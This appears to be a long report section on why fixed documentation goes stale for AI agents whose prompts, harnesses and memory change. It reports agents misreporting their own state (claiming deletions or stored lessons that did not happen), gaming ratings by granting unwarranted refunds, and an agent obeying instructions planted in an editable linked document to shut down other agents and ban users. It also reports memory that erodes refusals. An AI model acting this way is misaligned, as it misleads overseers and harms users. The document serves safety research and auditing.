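All software has changing state, and people have written manuals for it for decades. A database manual doesn't list the records a customer will store. Users add plug-ins and write spreadsheet formulas that the manufacturer never foresaw. Documentation for other software also goes out of date. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers software services at large technology companies, describes code and documentation diverging unnoticed until a customer encounters a failure or gets a wrong answer that nobody questions.

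The objection is right that change alone (premise 2) does not make a system impossible to describe. Agents differ from databases in how state affects behaviour, which belongs to premise 1. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) defines traditional software as software in which engineers write all the decision rules before the program receives any input, whereas an agent generates its decision logic as it runs. A new database record is data to which the old rules apply, but an agent's note to pay the timber merchant the same day works as a new rule. Cao's example is Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that saves successful procedures as reusable skills and rewrites them when they fall short, with no person involved.

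Cao makes the distinction too sharply, because a spreadsheet formula is also a rule that somebody adds later. Still, a person writes the formula on purpose, and it gives the same result every time. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to test agents, argues that nobody can exhaustively predict their behaviour from their design. A manual for the invoice assistant could therefore usefully explain how its loop, memory and approvals work, but the auditor could not work out from it what the building firm's copy will do on Friday.

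A second objection is that, although values change, a document can state their limits. The sign in a lift gives the maximum load, not the number of people inside. If the assistant's card stated that no copy can pay more than $10,000 without approval, and software enforced this, the statement would be true of both copies in December, whatever they had written in their notes. Dutta and Moharir call such a limit an agent's declared authority envelope, and the policy cards that Mavračić proposes consist largely of rules that allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person.

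This is the best answer to premise 3, since the maker can put a ceiling on a value without foreseeing it. But a ceiling that holds for every customer has to be as high as the most permissive customer wants, and a $10,000 ceiling is of little use to an auditor at clinics that chose $200. Each employer could declare a tighter limit, but then somebody has to update the declaration whenever the settings change. The assistant can also make mistakes below any ceiling. If a mistaken note leads it to pay the wrong supplier $150, it has stayed within its limits at both firms. So premise 3 is much weaker when applied to permissions, but it still applies to behaviour within them.

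The third objection, from philosophy, is that a fixed document can describe an agent's tendencies without predicting what a particular copy will do. A drug label similarly describes what a drug tends to do across many patients, doses and combinations with other drugs, not what will happen to one patient on one day. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply a similar idea to AI, proposing that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this view, memory and tools are part of the situation, like the patient's other medicines, and a card that reports tests across enough situations doesn't need to specify which one a particular copy is in. Alisch and colleagues provide some support for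 this view. They ran the same simulated world ten times from the same start, and although the agents' histories diverged, 32 of 37 measures of the world as a whole stayed stable.

It is difficult to decide whether the model or the whole agent has the disposition. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes, a thing has a disposition at a particular time, so it can gain or lose one. If the model has the dispositions, they stay fixed because its weights do, but the situations include every possible memory and set of tools, and a developer can test very few of those. If the whole agent has them, they change as it learns, as they did in *Learning on the Job*. A drug label, by contrast, can rely on every pill having the same ingredients. The stable measures in the simulation also mostly described groups and patterns of contact, and the results were found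 within one set-up.

The drug label comparison fits permissions even less well. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to define the term, separates what a thing can do because of its own make-up from what an authority allows it to do. A student changes by learning a programming language, but an employee can gain the power to give orders without changing. The assistant's skill at reading invoices is the first kind of capability, and its $5,000 limit is the second. The objection therefore narrows premise 1, since a card can and should describe a model's tendencies over the range its developer tested. It does not refute premise 2 for the agent as a whole.

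The last objection is that documents ought to be fixed. Auditors and courts need a text that a developer cannot quietly alter, and a page that showed only the current state would erase the evidence of what the company had promised. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends on such texts. According to Fortune (2026), it requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it.

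An early dispute under the law depended on exact wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had complied, called the framework's wording ambiguous, and cited the model's safety report, which stated that the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy. Both sides relied on documents that carried dates, which they could not have done if the text had changed every week. In a broader case, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses AI companies' public statements against them, including a passage on catastrophic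 harm from a registration statement that Anthropic had amended two days earlier.

This doesn't contradict the premises, but it shows that premise 4 applies only to some readers. A court that asks what the maker promised on 1 September needs the September card, which never goes out of date for that purpose. If the building firm's assistant wrongly pays out $4,800, the old figure of $500 helps show that the maker delivered a tighter limit and that someone at the firm raised it. But the firm's accountant needs the current limit to decide on 1 December whether to leave the assistant running over the weekend.

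A fixed document also does not ensure that people will use it as intended. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* gives the example of environmental impact statements, which United States law has required since 1970. They were supposed to inform decisions about large projects, but according to the paper, they often ended up justifying the projects instead.

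## Prompts and harnesses that change between releases

The building firm's copy of the invoice assistant ran on version 1.1 of its instructions, which the maker was testing without telling anyone. Companies that publish real agents revise their instructions many times a year. These instructions, together with context and tool definitions, make up the instruction stack, which is everything the harness sends the model besides the user's request. Most command-line coding agents install new releases automatically or press users to install them, as Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

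### What 1,886 releases sent to their models

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recorded the instruction stacks of five coding agents over most of their public history. They tried to run each of the 1,911 stable releases published before 25 August 2026 once, in a fresh container with an empty working folder and with the same 21-character message. A local server stood in for the model provider and stored the first request the harness sent to its main model. This worked for 1,886 releases, and the other 25 failed before sending a request. Reading the source code would not have been enough, because a harness assembles the request as it runs, and Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source.

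| Agent | Releases captured | First release | Change in request size, first to latest | Tool definitions as a share of the latest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 493 | February 2025 | 2.3 times as large | 77.4% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 174 | April 2025 | 7.8 times as large | 40.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 192 | June 2025 | 1.4 times as large | 18.9% |
| OpenCode (Anomaly) | 907 | June 2025 | Almost a quarter smaller | 63.2% |
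| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 120 | July 2025 | 4.5 times as large | 72.3% |

In each agent's latest release, the user's message made up less than 0.1% of the request. Claude Code's 20 tool definitions took up 57,346 of the request's 74,078 characters (77%), and its system prompt took up 13%. The tool definitions also contain instructions about behaviour. For example, the description of the Workflow tool limits its use to cases where the user has explicitly asked for several agents to work together. That description is 19,290 characters, longer than all of Claude Code's instruction text outside the tool definitions. A reader who had only the system prompt would miss most of the instructions the harness sends to the model.

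Paixão and colleagues then compared each release with the next. They masked values that vary anyway, such as the date and the version number, and found a change in the instructions or tools in 544 of 1,867 comparisons, or 29%. Most changes were small. Each agent's median edit was between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, but five to ten releases accounted for half of the characters edited in that agent's history.

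Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which the model could use to look up other tools when it needed them. The request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next day's release, 2.1.70, restored the definitions. Documentation based on 2.1.69 would therefore have been out of date within a day. A comparison of the releases before and after it would have shown little sign of the change. Net growth also understates how much the instruction text changed. Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters and removed 263,685, for a net gain of only 42,491.

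Some revisions affect the code that agents write. For a long series of releases, Claude Code's stack included an instruction to add no comments to code unless the user asked for them. Since version 2.1.154, the instruction has been to match how heavily the existing code is commented. OpenCode's stack included an instruction to credit the agent in each commit (a saved set of changes to code) until a release in August 2025 removed it. A researcher who used that credit to count OpenCode's contributions could have seen the count fall that month even if people were using the agent as much as before.

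Developers often don't explain why they changed the stack. For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to 496 units, mostly pull requests (proposals to change the code, with their discussion). Developers gave some reason in 90% of them, but explained why the stack itself had changed in only 48%. In the rest, they explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature, or gave no reason. They cited safety or security in only 13 units. In the 24 units where they gave a reason and changed text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, they cited the model's behaviour in 13 and safety in two. An auditor could use the history to see what changed and when, but would often have to guess whether an old instruction was still needed.

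The captures show what each harness sent but not its effect. They also cover only default settings and the first request of a session.

### When a release changes how the agent works

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for a month that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the company's products. The model weights had not changed, and customers who called the models directly through the API did not have the problem.

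On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at the lower setting. Users noticed the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness delete it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

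In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Claude Opus 4.7 had launched the same day the line was added, so users could easily have blamed the new model, but the drop also appeared with the older Opus 4.6.

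Publishing the whole instruction stack with every release would have revealed only the length limit. The reasoning effort is a setting sent alongside the stack, and the bug appeared only in sessions idle for an hour. A useful record of a harness therefore has to cover its instructions, its settings and how it handles the conversation history.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. It did not promise to publish the results.

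Ben Sghaier and colleagues isolated the effect of the harness by running the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests.

The agent's first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used about 668,000, over 70% more. Tokens are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (Spearman's ρ = 0.208, p = 0.231). One release raised token use by 52% in a day while the share solved stayed at 26%. It had passed all the project's automated checks because they tested whether the code worked, not how many tokens the agent used.

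Longer prompts explain only part of the increase. The opening request grew by about 8%, but the agent also called the model 18% more often. The harness resends the whole conversation with each call, so the two effects multiply. The experiment covers one model, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, a buyer who relied on figures for an early release could have roughly predicted how many tasks the agent would solve a few months later, but would have budgeted far too little for running it.

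### Instruction files that users write

Users also add to the stack. Many software projects contain an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, in which developers tell coding agents how to run the tests or lay out the code. The accounts department could give the invoice assistant a similar page of rules.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) traced the history of 2,303 such files. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between edits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and about three days for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 100 later edits, 92 altered the instructions. People mostly added text. A typical edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every agent. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that developers change their rules mainly to correct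 an agent's mistakes and seldom delete old rules.

The median gaps make most of the files seem more frequently edited than they are. A file that its owner edits twice in one afternoon and then leaves alone for a year contributes only one short gap. A minority of projects revise their instructions constantly, while many others hardly change them. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that only ten AGENTS.md files, 6% of its sample, had ten or more commits, and these accounted for 37% of all the commits.

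A single added line can have a large effect on the requests it applies to. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They took rules that people had added in real revisions, wrote requests to which each rule applied, and gave models either the old or the new version of the file. Across 16 open-weight models, the new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule by an average of 41 percentage points. In one note-taking skill, the new line told the model to read an index of projects before filing a note. None of 80 answers did so with the old version, and 43 did with the new one.

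Real harnesses usually show the model only a skill's name and description, and the agent decides whether to open the rest. In that setting, sandboxed agents kept about half of the improvement. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of 11 harnesses and found that they also load instruction files differently. Mistral Vibe puts the top-level AGENTS.md in the prompt but adds files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Hermes leaves out a whole file if any part of it looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, and OpenCode can fetch instructions from a web address, where someone else may edit them. An auditor with a copy of every file would still need the agent's logs to know what the model had read. The agent may also have written some of the text itself, since at least one project tells agents to update the instruction file when they learn something useful.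 The file then serves as a kind of persistent memory.

### How much the model alone predicts

Studies that compare models with harnesses seem to differ on whether the model determines nearly everything about an agent. If it did, revisions to prompts and harnesses would matter little, and a good model card would be enough.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses on 350 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness in the share of tasks solved was 27.4 percentage points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 12.5 points with GLM 5.1. When nine models ran in a single harness, OpenClaw, the best and worst models were 29.4 points apart. On these figures, the choice of harness could matter almost as much as the choice of model.

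*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found that changing the harness had a much smaller effect. Scores for twelve models in OpenClaw spanned 16.8 points, while scores for GPT-5.5 in five harnesses spanned only 4.9, and those for Claude Opus 4.7 in three harnesses spanned 7.2. This is partly because comparing more items usually produces a wider range, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the model mattered more than the harness on these tasks.

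Most of these numbers come from single runs, and an agent's score can change from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Chance could explain the whole 4.9-point spread between harnesses. It could also explain the 3% drop that Anthropic linked to its length limit, since the company does not report how often it repeated that evaluation.

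A gap of 27.4 points is too large to be due to chance. In a revised version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses on three models, running each pair three times. The widest gap was still 24.3 points, again on Qwen 3.6-flash. Part of the gap may come from how well they connected each harness to the benchmark. With GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 19.1% of the tasks through a minimal connection and 73.4% through a full one. This was largely because the minimal connection required the model to write its changes in an exact format, and the model often made small errors.

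*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses repeated runs as a baseline for judging the effect of changing the harness or the model. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running the same agent again changed the result of a median 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. With Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the newer release. A set of 45 tasks is too small to reveal moderate differences, but the result fits the Qwen Code experiment, in which 35 releases brought no clear change in the number of tasks solved.

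Liu and Han did find large effects in particular pairings. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue a reply that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. One model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

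The harness also matters when space in the context window is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks. The ordinary configuration kept the full conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. With a small window, the model solved 43 tasks in the ordinary configuration and 72 in the other, but the results were close when the window was about 13 times as large.

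Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks closer to the invoice assistant's, ran ten models in five harnesses. For the same model and set-up, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by a median of 8.6 points and a maximum of 15.4.

For coding agents, the model is usually a better guide than the harness to how many tasks the agent will solve, as long as the harness suits the model and leaves it enough room. The model is a poor guide to cost. Scores on these benchmarks also leave out much of what an instruction stack regulates, such as whether the agent asks before it acts or how much it tells the user. After a harness update, a card's account of what the model can do may therefore stay reasonably accurate, but the parts on cost and conduct need checking.

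### How long a description of the prompt stays accurate

Suppose the invoice assistant's maker had licensed a harness like one of these five and copied its full instruction stack into the card. A simple formula gives the chance that the copy is still accurate:

P = exp(−rate × age)

P is the probability that nothing has changed, the rate is the average number of changes per month, and the age is the number of months since the maker wrote the description. The formula assumes that changes occur independently and are equally likely at any time.

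The captures by Paixão and colleagues contain 544 changes across five agents' histories, which add up to about 75 months. That makes 7.3 changes per agent per month, or about one every four days. The number of releases would be a bad basis for this rate. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 10 to 18 releases a week for four of the five harnesses whose histories they studied, but these counts include test versions, and fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable. Most stable releases also did not change the stack.

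Many of those changes were trivial. Five to ten releases account for half of an agent's edits, and if we count those as the major revisions, there was one every 1.5 to 3 months over an average history of 15 months.

| Age of the description | Chance of no change at all | Chance of no major revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 79% | 98–99% |
| 1 week | 19% | 86–93% |
| 1 month | Less than 0.1% | 51–72% |
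| 3 months | Practically zero | 14–37% |

On this estimate, an exact copy of the stack would probably be out of date within three days, while a general description might last a month or two. Both are averages over five agents, and OpenCode alone published nearly half of the releases, so these figures may be too pessimistic for an agent that changes more slowly.

Changes come in bursts with quieter periods in between, so the assumption that they are independent and evenly spread is also wrong. One change often causes the next, as when Claude Code restored its tool definitions after a day or Anthropic withdrew the length limit after four days. Developers also revise a harness before a new model comes out.

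Bursts can make the formula badly wrong even when the average rate is right. For example, an agent's stack might change seven times every four weeks, once a day for a week and then not at all for three weeks. The formula gives a 17% chance that a given seven-day period will pass without a change, but the true figure is 54%. A description would stay accurate for three weeks if written just after the busy week, but only for a day or so if written just before it. Whether the developer has been making changes recently is therefore more informative than the document's age.

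A reader who can see which version is running can compare it with the version on the card and doesn't need the estimate. But some commercial products don't show a version number. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, included such products, so the researchers recorded the date of every attempt and described the results as dated snapshots.

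## Persistent memory

The two copies of the invoice assistant came to differ partly because they had stored different notes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write the reusable configuration of an agent as three parts:

A<sub>t</sub> = (S<sub>t</sub>, H<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>)

S covers memory, skills, tools and context. H covers the harness and its workflow, θ is the model's weights, and t counts the rounds of change. A model name identifies θ and a release number identifies most of H, but neither identifies S, which the agent can change by itself during a job.

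### Kinds of agent memory

People use the word "memory" for several things with different authors and lifetimes.

| Kind | What it holds | Who usually writes it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current conversation and tool results | User, model and tools | The harness sends it with each request until the session ends |
| Notes | Facts and lessons from earlier sessions | The agent | The harness loads the file, or the agent opens it |
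| Rule files | Standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md | People, sometimes the agent | The harness loads them at the start, or when the agent enters a folder |
| Retrieved records | Past conversations and documents in a searchable store | Memory software, often by summarising | A search picks the ones that resemble the current task |
| Saved skills | Procedures or code for one kind of task | People or the agent | Name and description first, the rest if the agent opens it |
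| Retraining | Changed weights | The developer, or a self-training system | The model itself is different |

Notes, rule files, retrieved records and saved skills count as persistent memory when the agent writes them. Retraining also preserves experience, but it produces a new model, which a developer can name, test and describe in a new model card.

How a text reaches the model can matter as much as its wording. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same rules by several routes. Claude Code followed the rules in 32 of 36 runs when the file was called CLAUDE.md, and in 14 of 36 when it was called AGENTS.md, a name Claude Code ignores. Retrieval adds more uncertainty. The best of three retrieval systems returned only 79% of a project's shared history on the first lookup, and the weakest returned 58%.

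### How a note gets into a later request

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps its memory in plain text files, so the steps are easy to follow in OpenClaw's *Memory*. Suppose the invoice assistant does the same. On Monday 14 September, it asks the clerk about a $1,940 invoice from a cleaning company, and the clerk approves it.

1. Something triggers a write. The clerk may ask the assistant to remember the supplier, or the model may decide to save something unprompted. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information just before the harness shortens a long conversation. Here the model writes, "Invoices from this supplier are always fine."
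2. The harness stores the line in a file for that day, to which the agent only adds, or in MEMORY.md, a curated file for longer-term notes.
3. Something selects the line later. The agent reads the files for today and yesterday when a session starts. An older line can come back through a search tool, if the agent happens to search for something that matches it.
4. The line enters the next request as text, alongside the instructions and the new invoice, and the model produces its next action from all of it.

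The clerk approved one invoice, but the stored line is a general rule with no author and no amount.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, express the last two steps in one formula:

y = π<sub>θ</sub>([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M is the store, M(x) is the set of entries selected for that task, and the brackets mean that the harness joins the two into one input. The function π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ, and y is its output. Let x be "deal with this $1,940 invoice from the cleaning company". On 14 September M(x) is empty and y is a question to the clerk. On 15 September M(x) contains the new line, and y may be a payment. The task and the weights are the same on both days, but the new line changes the model's input. Models usually pick their output partly at random, so the new line changes the probability of each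 action. The output can also change without a new entry, because a different search may select different entries.

### Experiments that change only the memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before it had any stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though its weights had not changed.

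In another experiment, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings those actions had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good ratings but hurt the user or the business. Without memory, none of the models did so in any case. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows that a bad history can lead agents to make harmful choices, but it doesn't measure how often agents acquire one.

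They also let a simulated customer service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was one simulation with few test questions, but it suggests that memory can change behaviour suddenly, and a monthly check could easily miss the day this happens.

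Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmless experience is enough to cause the problem. Seven models collected experience only from benign web and household tasks, and the researchers then measured how often each agent complied with harmful requests. The rate rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points for every model on all three benchmarks. In the cases that flipped from safe to unsafe, the team found that most of the stored experience described how to get a task done, which gave the agent more reasons to act and none to refuse. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

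Memory may be only more input. Prompts already vary, and any longer prompt might distract a model. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Web: no memory | Web: with memory | Web: longer prompt only | Household: no memory | Household: with memory | Household: longer prompt only |
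|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Some of the increases are small enough that each could be chance, but memory raised the rate in all ten comparisons, while the longer prompt mostly left it near where it started. So the increases came more from the content of the notes than from their length. The objection is right that memory works as input, as the formula shows. The difference that matters for documentation is that the clerk doesn't type or see this input, and the maker can't put it on a card.

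Memory can also make an agent less safe when nobody attacks it and every entry is accurate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations mounted over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. If the researchers had only counted violations over time, they would have blamed memory for something the emails caused.

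To separate the two, they saved copies of the memory at intervals and gave each copy the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the rate of such answers usually rose as the history grew. It reached 30% to 50% for several designs that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent items. Most of the increase remained when they shuffled the history. They had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use, though a random set of requests showed the same rise at a lower level.

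They ran a different test on OpenClaw and a similar platform. Each agent had a saved note describing a workflow that exposed passwords or keys, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agent exposed the credentials more often as the amount of unrelated notes increased. The size of the increase is a rough estimate because there were only 20 test requests. This result gives the objection some support, since the volume of text seems to have mattered and the researchers did not compare the notes with an equally long prompt of another kind.

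When an agent with misleading memory fails, the memory isn't always the cause. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading entries. On questions about topics such as health and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67% of the time with the memory and 27% without it. On tasks that used tools, the two Qwen models it compared were unsafe 77% to 78% of the time in the first round, with or without the memory. An investigator who found misleading notes in one of those Qwen agents could easily have blamed them for a failure that would have happened anyway.

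Switching memory off is rarely a good answer, because memory also makes agents more useful. *Learning on the Job*, for instance, found large gains from it. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), removing memory ended the misleading answers the study measured, but accuracy on personalised tasks fell to 1%.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

A skill or small program that an agent saves can have more effect than a note, because the agent may reuse it without working through the problem again. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to build a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. On average the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, sometimes because the tool was flawed and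 sometimes because they used a sound tool carelessly.

In another example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. It would have passed a test on customer data.

### Agents of Chaos

The experiments so far used simulated work or benchmarks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on a live server in February 2026, with email, a chat service and memory files that the agents could edit. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. Stored state, or the lack of it, mattered in several cases.

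In the most worrying case, a researcher who did not own the agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save the link in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it, and the researcher later added invented holidays with special instructions. Ash followed the instructions about half the time at first, and every time after some rewording. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned. An auditor who copied Ash's memory file every day would have found the same harmless-looking link each time.

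Deletion was also incomplete. After a researcher complained about being named in a public post, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory file and daily logs and reported that the record was gone. But the current session still contained the whole conversation, and another researcher noticed that Ash still knew who the first researcher was.

In another case, missing memory caused the harm. Ash had caught someone using its owner's display name in one channel. When the same person opened a new private channel, Ash had no access to that history and accepted the false identity. It followed that person's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and accept a new administrator.

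Two agents, Doug and Mira, agreed to remember their conversations with a researcher who did not own them. Without telling the owner, each created a file on the researcher that grew with every exchange. Mira later said it had learned a lesson and would refuse certain requests from then on, but the team found no such entry in its memory files. An agent's account of what it has stored is therefore poor evidence. A researcher also set Ash and another agent, Flux, talking to see whether they would get stuck in a loop, and during the hour-long exchange they wrote a new skill for coordinating with each other.

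These cases show that such failures can occur outside a benchmark. They don't show how common the failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and had ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent.

### "Invoices from this supplier are always fine"

The first line of the invoice assistant's card describes the assistant's memory as empty, so the note makes that line false. But any note would make it false, even a harmless one about the clerk's preferred date format, so an auditor learns very little from finding the line out of date.

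The third line, that the assistant pays invoices above $500 only after a member of staff approves, matters more. Whether it is still true depends on how the approval works. If the harness checks the amount and waits for a person to press a button, the line is still true whatever the note contains. If the payment tool only has a field where the model records that staff have approved, the model can fill it in because of the note, and the line becomes false without anyone changing a setting.

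The assistant never needed approval for payments below $500, but the note could still lead it to skip the comparison with the ledger or pay a duplicate. The card also warns that nobody tested the assistant on deceptive emails. That warning is more serious now, because a fraudster who imitates the cleaning company benefits from the company's good name.

Xie and colleagues, writing about privacy, name both mistakes in the note. "Persistent Consent Fallacy" means treating permission given once as permanent, and "Single Case Generalization" means making a rule out of one example. An agent can also produce such a note by saving someone's claim without recording who made it. If the cleaning company had written in an email that its invoices were always approved in advance, the assistant might have stored that as a fact.

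In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether saved memories imply more authority than their sources had. They used 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated something directly, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool or the assistant. They combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations some memories implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of these claims.

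The researchers then gave agents memories without a source. The agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they were not telling the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what each memory could authorise worked much better. In a test of the whole process with one set of models, automatic labels cut forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero without reducing the number of legitimate tasks completed. A maker could build such labels into the invoice assistant and describe them on the card, but they would not recover information that the assistant had failed to save.

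### What a maker can document in advance

The maker of the invoice assistant knows a good deal about its memory before the first customer turns it on:

- Type of store: text files, a searchable database or saved code, and whether entries can contain links to outside documents.
- Who may write: the assistant, staff, or anyone who can send it an email.
- Selection: which entries the harness loads every time and which depend on a search.
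- Retention: how long entries last, and whether the software summarises or merges them.
- Deletion: who can delete an entry, and whether that also removes it from open sessions, backups and logs.

The maker could also fill the memory with a few hundred realistic notes, repeat its tests at intervals as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and publish the results. These would be much more useful than a score for an empty memory, though they would reflect typical notes rather than any particular firm's.

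Static documentation can't describe what an agent's notes will contain or what effect they will have. Even someone who has the notes may find their effect hard to judge. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that retrieved five memories and then leaked the user's credentials. Neutralising one of them prevented the leak, but neutralising any of the other four did not. The paper argues that features of the text, such as how suspicious or relevant it looks, can't reliably identify the memory responsible, so finding it requires neutralising each memory in turn and rerunning the task. An agent may also ignore what it has stored. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents given the right fact failed to act on it about half the time.

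### The privacy of memory contents

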